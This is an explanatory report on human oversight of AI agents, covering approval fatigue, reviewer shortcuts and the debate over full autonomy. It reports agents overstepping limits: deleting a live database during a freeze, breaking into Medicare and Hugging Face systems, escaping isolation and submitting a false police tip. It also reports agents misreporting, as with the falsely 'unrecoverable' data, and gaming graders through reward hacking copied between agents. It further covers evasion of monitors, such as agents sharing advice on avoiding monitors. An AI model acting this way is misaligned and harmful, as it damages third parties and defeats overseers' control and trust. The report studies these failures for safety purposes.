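The developers set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most gave it small tasks that finished quickly, so skipping the live view was often reasonable. For the final review, they relied on four shortcuts:

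- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed code, explanations and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

In interviews, one developer described releasing a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another developer also read every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly what the code did. The developers interviewed varied widely in how carefully they reviewed code, but the interviews didn't measure how many errors each approach caught.

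The experiments help assess two of the shortcuts. In the Python study, participants failed to resolve 61 percent of the silent defects, which were faults in code that had passed its checks. The browsing studies show that a sensible plan can make a wrong answer more convincing. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary when there is more output than anyone can read. That is a fair explanation of why developers use them, but the shortcuts are most dangerous when the tests are weak or the subject is unfamiliar.

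Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss the harm these actions do, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. In the shop, the developer could read every line of the checkout fix and never discover that the agent had deleted the old discount records while testing it.

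Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but awareness alone evidently doesn't make people careful. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions during quality checks, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

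### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. This is a stronger claim than that people review badly. Their argument has several steps, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

Agents produce more material than people can examine, so users fall back on shortcuts. The interviews support this, and in the experiments people missed many errors even when the tasks were short.

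The next step in the argument is that people who delegate work get less practice at it and lose skill. This step relies most on research from other settings. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but neither involved supervising an agent. One user of AI tools whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty", which is plausible but was not measured.

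The argument also depends on less skilled people catching fewer errors. The Python study gives this some support. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. But the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill.

The same study found no association between experience with agents and the detection of silent defects. Frequent users might have done worse if months of delegation had badly damaged their judgement, or better if they had adapted well to supervising agents, but a sample of 36 could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction. Testing the claim properly would require measuring the same people's detection rates before and after months of supervising agents, preferably alongside similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

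Some evidence also suggests that people can get better at oversight. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice with the software may explain part of the gain, and participants' confidence didn't match their results any better in the second round.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, whereas users have to authorise an agent's actions while a longer plan is still under way. This difference may make adaptation harder, but it isn't a reason to expect adaptation to fail.

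### The proposed feedback loop through training

Reviewer fatigue could also affect how agents are trained. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users accept their work. If a tired developer approves any release that comes with a confident summary, training on those approvals could teach the model to write confident summaries. Those summaries would make later releases easier to approve without checking, and the new approvals would reinforce the behavior. A model might also learn which failures people tend to overlook.

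The loop can occur only if training or product decisions treat approvals as signs of success, persuading the reviewer is easier than doing the work correctly, and no independent check reveals that approved work is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". Their closest evidence is that people prefer chatbots that validate them, and they don't report a case of the loop occurring in an agent's training.

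One part of the loop has some experimental support. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people a clearer presentation of an agent's work, those who accepted wrong answers became more confident in their judgement. A display that looks helpful can therefore increase misplaced confidence, which a model rewarded for approval could learn to exploit. The researchers prepared the presentation by hand, so the study doesn't show that training would produce the same effect.

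Developers could weaken the loop without making every reviewer more attentive. They could compare a sample of approvals with independent tests, or give less weight to approvals that arrived within seconds. For the discount bug, a test that tries to use the same discount code twice is a much better training signal than a click on "accept".

### Do more interruptions show better monitoring?

Interruption counts, like acceptance rates, don't measure whether people catch errors. Two people could each interrupt 9 percent of turns, one to stop harmful actions and the other out of impatience with slow ones. People often respond to worries about falling approval rates by pointing out that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, but this doesn't show that those users catch more errors.

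The little evidence on how people monitor agents is not very encouraging. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely followed an agent's reasoning live, and some noticed trouble mainly because a run took unusually long. Run time can reveal an agent that is stuck in a loop, but not one that quickly deletes the wrong records.

Visible activity is also a poor measure of attention. In the Python study, the amount of typing and cursor movement didn't distinguish the people who resolved silent defects from those who missed them. Successful participants spent about 62 percent of their time without typing, compared with 43 percent for the others, possibly because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. A company that rewarded frequent interventions could therefore be rewarding the wrong behaviour. To show that interruptions work, researchers would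 have to count how many known errors people stop in time and how many good runs they interrupt.

### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

The obvious response to approval fatigue is to ask people to approve fewer actions. In the example with 1,000 requests, suppose an automated approver lets 900 run, including one of the ten harmful ones, and sends the other 100 to a person. The careful reviewer, who caught eight harmful requests before, must now catch eight of the remaining nine, or 89 percent, to match that result. The random reviewer has to catch only about 8 percent to match their own earlier result. Filtering therefore helps inattentive reviewers most, as long as the shorter list makes them at least slightly more attentive.

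In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten brought no visible improvement. In one condition, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. Participants approved 46 percent of those seven, compared with 40 percent among people who decided on all 18 actions. But the whole session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to test what happens after hundreds of prompts.

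Participants in a third condition, who set rules in advance, blocked about 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 60 percent for people who had no rules and decided every time. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when asked, they approved 133 of the 199 actions that went beyond the request. Choosing "never" for reading private data would have stopped all the unrequested reading without blocking anything the task needed, but only ten of the 35 participants did so.

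It is unclear why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that they had already taken precautions, but Yan didn't test this. The groups also weren't fully randomised, because late recruits all joined the rules condition. Participants felt equally in control in all three conditions, so a company can't judge whether its permission system works from how in control users feel.

Changing when people get involved may be more useful than changing how often. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than whether they corrected it. Plan-based strategies had fewer problematic actions, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred. This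 is another reason to state what the agent is allowed to do before it starts work.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of confirmations as a scheduling problem. Their model balances the time people lose to interruptions against the time they lose redoing later steps after an early mistake. This is a sensible way to avoid wasted work, but the schedule that takes the least time may not catch the most errors.

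*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone. A developer who sees "Permanently delete 4,000 discount records, with no backup" has a better chance of catching an error than one who sees only the command.

### Clearer summaries and deliberate friction

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better display helps people find errors. Their interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant screenshot or text. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with this interface and 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, but with 12 participants that difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

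The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because people rejected fewer correct answers. The average confidence of people who accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The new interface helps people review faster, but this study gives no reason to expect that they will miss fewer errors. The ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to the false confidence, since the interface also showed a tick whenever the agent's log incorrectly recorded success.

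Deliberate friction instead makes approval slower. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" To counter anchoring, the shop's developer might have to name the records that are safe to delete before seeing the agent's list.

Experiments in which people make decisions with an AI recommendation suggest that steps that add friction can reduce overreliance, though users may dislike them. With agents, the main danger is that people learn to answer any added question automatically, just as they learned to click "accept". Friction is therefore easier to justify for a few irreversible actions than for every file edit.

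### Rotation, practice and planted errors

Breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI should help people stay alert and keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues base these proposals mainly on research into attention and on fields such as aviation, and they offer no trial showing that rotation helps people catch a larger share of agents' errors. The evidence for skill practice is slightly stronger because better programmers caught more defects in the Python study, but the researchers did not test whether training would help weaker programmers catch as many.

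Relieving monotony may also take more than a change of schedule. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors who reviewed AI conversations over three months. A filter that let them choose which conversations to examine made the work more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference, because they couldn't see whether a correction affected the system's later behaviour. Developers who approve agent actions likewise have little reason to keep reading them if their refusals seem to change nothing.

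Planting known errors would address this problem and measure how often people catch them. Airport security similarly inserts images of threats into baggage scans. The shop could add a harmless imitation of a dangerous request to the developer's queue, block it from running, and immediately tell the developer whether they caught it. The gain between rounds in the Python study suggests that such feedback could help. The apparent drop after a single correct task suggests that one planted error a month would do little to keep people alert. Planted errors are also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, and people may learn to recognise the tests if their pay or position depends on the score.

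None of these measures helps much if the reviewer isn't free to refuse. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues would also separate the reviewer from whoever benefits when the output is approved. For the shop, that means having the release reviewed by a second developer who knows the payment system, has time set aside to read the change, and won't be blamed if the discount bug stays open until Monday.

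## What has gone wrong when agents acted without a human check?

Incident reports describe agents that damaged or broke into real systems while no one was approving their actions. Nobody planned these incidents, whereas researchers who test reviewers decide in advance which errors to look for. The best-documented cases of 2026 come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most happened during training or testing, when the models ran without some of the safeguards in the companies' public products. The cases are good evidence of what an unsupervised agent may do, but they don't reliably show how often customers' agents do it.

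### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to posts he published during the project, he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him the data could not be recovered, but he tried to restore it anyway and succeeded.

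The agent could write directly to the live database, and the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. A prompt asking Lemkin to approve the deletion would probably have stopped it, since he had already forbidden much smaller changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Separation is more dependable than an approval prompt because it works even if the user approves without reading.

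### From a spending question to a government server

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was working on a request to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

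The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed personal information or deleted anything. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) also reports that the agents didn't access individuals' medical records.

The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, which was late morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Staff were probably at work, but apparently nothing drew their attention to the run. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare 29 days after that, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public,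 and the agency's staff began to deal with the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Nobody could approve every web request in billions of runs, and most requests would be harmless. A narrower trigger for human review might have been enough. The agent's failed attempt to reach restricted data at the first agency was a warning sign. If software had paused the run there, a person could have ended it before the agent tried Medicare. An alert without a pause would have helped only if somebody had reacted before the agent's next attempt.

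### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

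On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions". The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

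This is the clearest case for an approval gate. Anyone who saw the message and the site's name would almost certainly have refused, even without knowing anything about code. But the test was automated, and pausing it for a person to approve every form would have defeated much of its purpose. A list of permitted actions would have taken less effort and been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it would have blocked any action nobody had thought of. Anthropic instead switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

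### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

People had several chances to stop the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to a security test in which agents had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But the agents found weaknesses in a shared internal service and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

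| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team notices the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | After OpenAI rebuilds the service, agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
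| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI alert leads staff to the agents and then to Hugging Face |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some of it into a public dataset. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Someone at OpenAI had therefore noticed the behaviour about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board. They fixed the faults they could see and let the tests resume. A human check would plausibly have prevented the attack if the people who saw the first signs had been able to stop the runs, or had reached someone who could. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes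 that the alarm is false.

A person could also have told the agents that OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had found the hidden text. Most of the agents already had the text, but they kept attacking because they had read online that the test included such a check. Since it didn't, the break-in didn't improve their scores. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. An agent that could stop and report an impossible task would have had less reason to look for answers on other companies' servers.

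OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. They weren't running on these tests. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring and a different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect. OpenAI also found that using ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold, without a human reviewer.

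### Sorting the causes

The false tip followed from incomplete instructions, but in another set of incidents the instructions were false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A set-up error had connected it to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems.

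| Case | Access beyond the job | Restriction treated as an obstacle | Unclear or false instructions | Missed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live database, 2025 | Could delete live data | The freeze | None known | None known |
| Medicare portal | Could reach restricted files | The portal's access limits | None known | The failed attempt at another agency |
| Police tip | Could submit forms on real sites | None | No rule about forms | The submission in the logs |
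| Hugging Face | Could reach a shared service with an internet connection | The isolation of the agents | Mistaken idea of how the test was scored | The messages seen in May |
| Four security tests | Accidental internet connection | None known | Real systems described as a simulation | Unexpected internet traffic |

None of these cases had an effective approval gate before the harmful action. That alone explains little, because vast numbers of other training and test runs also had no gate and did no comparable damage. The other causes are a better guide to which kind of check would have helped.

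Excessive access is the easiest problem to fix without relying on someone to pay attention. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to its user's computer changed the system until the machine was unusable. Running the agent on a test copy would have kept the damage off the user's machine.

Telling an agent to ask for permission offers little protection if it treats restrictions as obstacles, because an agent trying to get around one refusal is unlikely to risk another. Software has to enforce the approval requirement. Asking a person can help when instructions are unclear, but the false instructions in the four security tests would probably have misled a reviewer too. Someone who had read the same briefing could have approved an attack on a real company, believing it was simulated.

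People usually read the logs too late to prevent the first harmful action, though doing so can prevent the next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, added after the incidents, that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who then has to investigate. The safety of the outside system no longer depends on how quickly that person responds.

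### What changes when there are many agents

Developers had already reported agents that pass errors to each other, but the Hugging Face agents also passed on goals and permissions. One of them reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused for approval. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, with no human involved.

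Some agents left the message board after judging the activity unethical, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

Similar exchanges took place in public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The agents shared advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page.

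Misconduct can spread through shared work even if the agents never message each other. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found a flaw in the automatic checker, and the platform added every proof that passed to a common library. Agents looking there for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

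These accounts can't show how much the agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent probably wouldn't have found OpenAI's internal message board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The agents that read the board may therefore already have been more inclined to misbehave. To tell whether reading the board changed their behavior, researchers would need an experiment that controls what each agent sees.

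### Vaid's experiments on copied cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that made the faulty test pass.

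Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Another experiment traced much of this increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with four of 68 agents in teams that were not given it.

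Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In later experiments, Vaid planted the cheat and varied one detail at a time, which gave the strongest evidence that exposure caused the difference. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used most, and from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1.

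Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the cheat doesn't always spread. But it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. About 80 percent of the 20,111 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the total is a poor guide to how widely the result applies.

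The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Over several rounds, each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent within three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned after the first rounds, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the planted files. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

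These results also limit what we can conclude from the chained-error calculation, because it treated each step's mistakes as independent. When agents copy each other, one bad step can make many others fail in the same way.

### Why rejecting a cheat has a limited effect

One might expect a reviewer to end the problem by refusing the cheat. Vaid tested several versions of this with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
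|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| The same cheat without a label | 88% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised its author | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so the exact gaps between them are uncertain. The last row is particularly hard to interpret. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Some of the 59 might have cheated without an example, since 33 percent of agents in the first team experiment cheated before seeing anyone's work. The audit result is more convincing because the researcher planted the same cheat and changed what the file said about it.

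Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An "accepted" label on a cheating submission acts as permission, and the submission also shows a method that works. Rejection removes the permission but leaves the method in the file. The incentive to cheat is especially strong in these tasks because every honest solution fails the faulty test. In one experiment, seeing honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14 percent, even though the agents had no example of cheating to copy.

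Human reviewers may therefore need to do more than refuse a submission. If the shop's coding agent writes code that passes a discount test without fixing the bug, the developer should also keep that code out of the files that other agents consult. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before marking anything as accepted, but leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat would stop agents from copying it. Starting a new session may also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. Without an earlier cheat, both rates were 32 percent.

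An honest agent's warning about the faulty test worked better if the cheat had not already been marked as accepted. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the file marked it as accepted. In another experiment, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. These warnings came from other agents. A person's warning might carry more weight, but it would have to arrive before an automatic check approved the work.

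### What a list of incidents leaves out

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list is useful for learning how agents fail, but it can't give a failure rate because the total number of runs is unknown.

The rate of harmful actions depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking, and found only the same four cases of unauthorised access, or one in 120 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. In those runs, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had asked the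 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately left the internet connected. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the risk that the shop's deployment agent will damage its servers.

Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while preparing transcripts for METR. In the wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a preliminary scan had flagged. A company that searches this thoroughly can find more incidents than one that keeps no logs, even if its own agents are safer.

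Companies then decide what to publish. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. Incidents at companies that search less thoroughly or are more secretive may never become public, so the prominence of OpenAI and Anthropic in these lists doesn't show that their agents behave worst.

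Incident lists also leave out most cases where a check worked. If the shop's developer refuses to delete the old discount records, there is no damage and probably no report. To estimate how much harm human approval prevents, researchers would have to count harmful actions per run in similar jobs with and without a reviewer. Anthropic's comparison of manually approved and auto-mode sessions is only a first step.

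## Should agents be allowed to run with no human involvement?

Nobody has measured how much harm human approval prevents in ordinary use, so the debate about full autonomy relies heavily on argument. The two sides partly agree. Critics of full autonomy don't want a person to approve every file read, and Anthropic opposes a legal duty to approve every action but still tells customers to review important production changes themselves. The two sides disagree mainly about whether any job justifies removing people altogether, and who should decide.

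### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems on five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it picks a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The paper calls agents "fully autonomous" only if they can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints".

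The argument has four premises:

1. Each step up the scale transfers some control from people to the system.
2. Risks to people grow as they give up control, because the agent can take actions that nobody foresaw and early errors carry over into later steps.
3. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override the limits that people set for it.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, and semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

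The conclusion is that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

To support the second premise, Mitchell and her co-authors examined how more autonomy would affect 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. They concluded that it increases risks to safety, security and privacy, and brings both risks and opportunities for five other values, including efficiency and equity. They explain the security risk most clearly. At the lower four levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block contact with outside parties, but an agent that writes its own code can create a breach that the developers never considered. The analysis draws on research papers, marketing and news reports, so it gives good reasons to expect more risk but can't show how much more.

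The strongest reply to the 2025 argument is that enforced limits may matter more than approvals. The shop's coding agent ranks at the top of the scale because it writes and runs new code whenever it tests a fix. But if it works in a sandbox without access to the live shop, it stays within predefined constraints even if it runs all night without approval. A refund agent with three fixed tools ranks lower, yet it could do far more damage by sending money to the wrong people. The 2025 argument is therefore stronger against agents without firm limits than against every agent that runs without approval.

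Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People recognised the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports human checks, but this check worked because people had independent evidence. A developer who sees only an agent's own summary has much less evidence for spotting an error.

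Two of the same authors returned to this problem in 2026 with Samir Passi. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer present doesn't make oversight reliable, and that companies leave users with nearly all of the burden of oversight. This weakens the fourth premise, though it doesn't contradict the earlier conclusion. A semi-autonomous system offers a better balance of risk only if the control that people keep works.

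### People first, autonomy later

A second argument is that developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before they pursue full autonomy. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*. They hold that current agents still invent facts, misread vague instructions, and leave nobody clearly accountable. A person can correct the facts, clarify the instructions and answer for the result.

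They expect the best amount of human involvement to fall as models improve. Mitchell and her 2025 co-authors disagree and would keep people in control even of artificial general intelligence. A much more reliable model would therefore weaken the case for human-agent systems but leave much of the case against full autonomy intact.

Zou and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula for the usefulness of a system:

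U = V × S − C_h − C_e

V is the value of a successful task, S is the success rate, C_h is the cost of human involvement, and C_e is the cost of errors, including harm to reputation and society. The right amount of human involvement is the amount that maximizes U. The paper gives no measured values, so the formula clarifies the argument but doesn't prove it.

It does lead to a useful test for a single review step. Suppose an agent fails on a share p of its jobs, and a reviewer finds and repairs a share d of those failures at a cost of c per job. If each uncaught failure loses the value V and causes a further loss L, the review is worthwhile when:

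p × d × (V + L) > c

Suppose a checkout fix is worth £100, the agent gets one in ten wrong, and a review costs £15. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of failures is worth paying if each failure causes more than £87.50 of loss beyond the £100 value of the fix. If the reviewer catches only 20 percent, that further loss must exceed £650. Even the weaker reviewer can be good value when failures are rare but very expensive. If one job in 1,000 fails and each failure costs £100,000, that reviewer saves an average of about £20 per job for a £15 review.

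This supports human review where mistakes are very expensive and counts against it where they cost little. The calculation assumes that reviewers never spoil correct work and that the shop counts losses to other people, which it has little reason to do unless the law or its customers force it to.

The obvious objections to involving people are that they are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. Zou and his co-authors accept that waiting for people is a problem in time-critical work, and suggest that agents do most subtasks alone and involve people only at critical decisions. They also argue that even imperfect feedback often contains context that a model lacks. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since scores in the hour-long tool-building sessions were lower with constant human guidance than with none.

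When AutoGen's creators introduced the framework in 2023, they also urged caution. They thought fully autonomous conversations could be useful in many settings, but warned about high-risk applications and called for protection against cascading failures. They advised developers to start in ALWAYS mode, even if they eventually wanted more autonomy, and to consider NEVER mode after some success on a small scale.

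### The case against mandatory approval

Waiting for approval can cause harm. While the discount fix sits in a queue, customers can keep applying the same code twice. If a reviewer approves the fix without reading it, the shop still has this delay, and managers may believe the release is safe because it was approved. If the shop can easily reverse a bad release, it may gain nothing by waiting.

Anthropic recommends that governments not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because such a rule would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds that users mostly want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy, not each step.

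*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written by Gomes and McPeak for the coding-tool company Cursor, also cites approval fatigue as a reason to ask for approval less often. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument, because customers get more work from an agent that interrupts them less, but independent experiments also found that people approve harmful requests.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of tool calls appear irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in its sample. The other actions can be reversed in practice only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The shop can roll back a bad release in minutes, but if it discovers the overcharging a month later, some customers may already have paid overdraft fees. Skipping approval is therefore easier to justify when a test or an alarm would reveal the error quickly.

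Anthropic's recommendation has two other limits. First, its strongest evidence comes from programming, where people can test the output before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that people may move more slowly from approval to monitoring in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Second, the argument against approving every action does not rule out requiring approval for a few. A regulator can check whether a bank requires a signature for large transfers much more easily than whether someone was "in a position" to intervene.

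Independent defences of full autonomy are rarer and more conditional. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by three researchers at the University of Washington, comes closest to one. It accepts that the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but gives two reasons to build one. Developers may be able to show that human intervention makes the output worse, or they may run the agent in a closed environment that contains any harm. The first reason would require comparing the same jobs with and without real people. The second requires proof that the environment is closed, and OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet from one that was supposed to be.

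Some people go further and argue that better-aligned models will make human oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on human preferences can't replace oversight because of the feedback loop they describe. Both replies are convincing about current systems, but they are weaker reasons to rule out full autonomy forever, because a future model might earn trust through independent tests instead of users' approval.

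### Certificates for a level of autonomy

Between a ban and free choice, one option is to have an outside body set a ceiling. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates", which would work like this for the shop's deployment agent:

1. The company that built the agent gives the outside body a private working copy, together with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent operates at level 4 and no higher.
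2. The body runs its own tests to check that the agent behaves as described.
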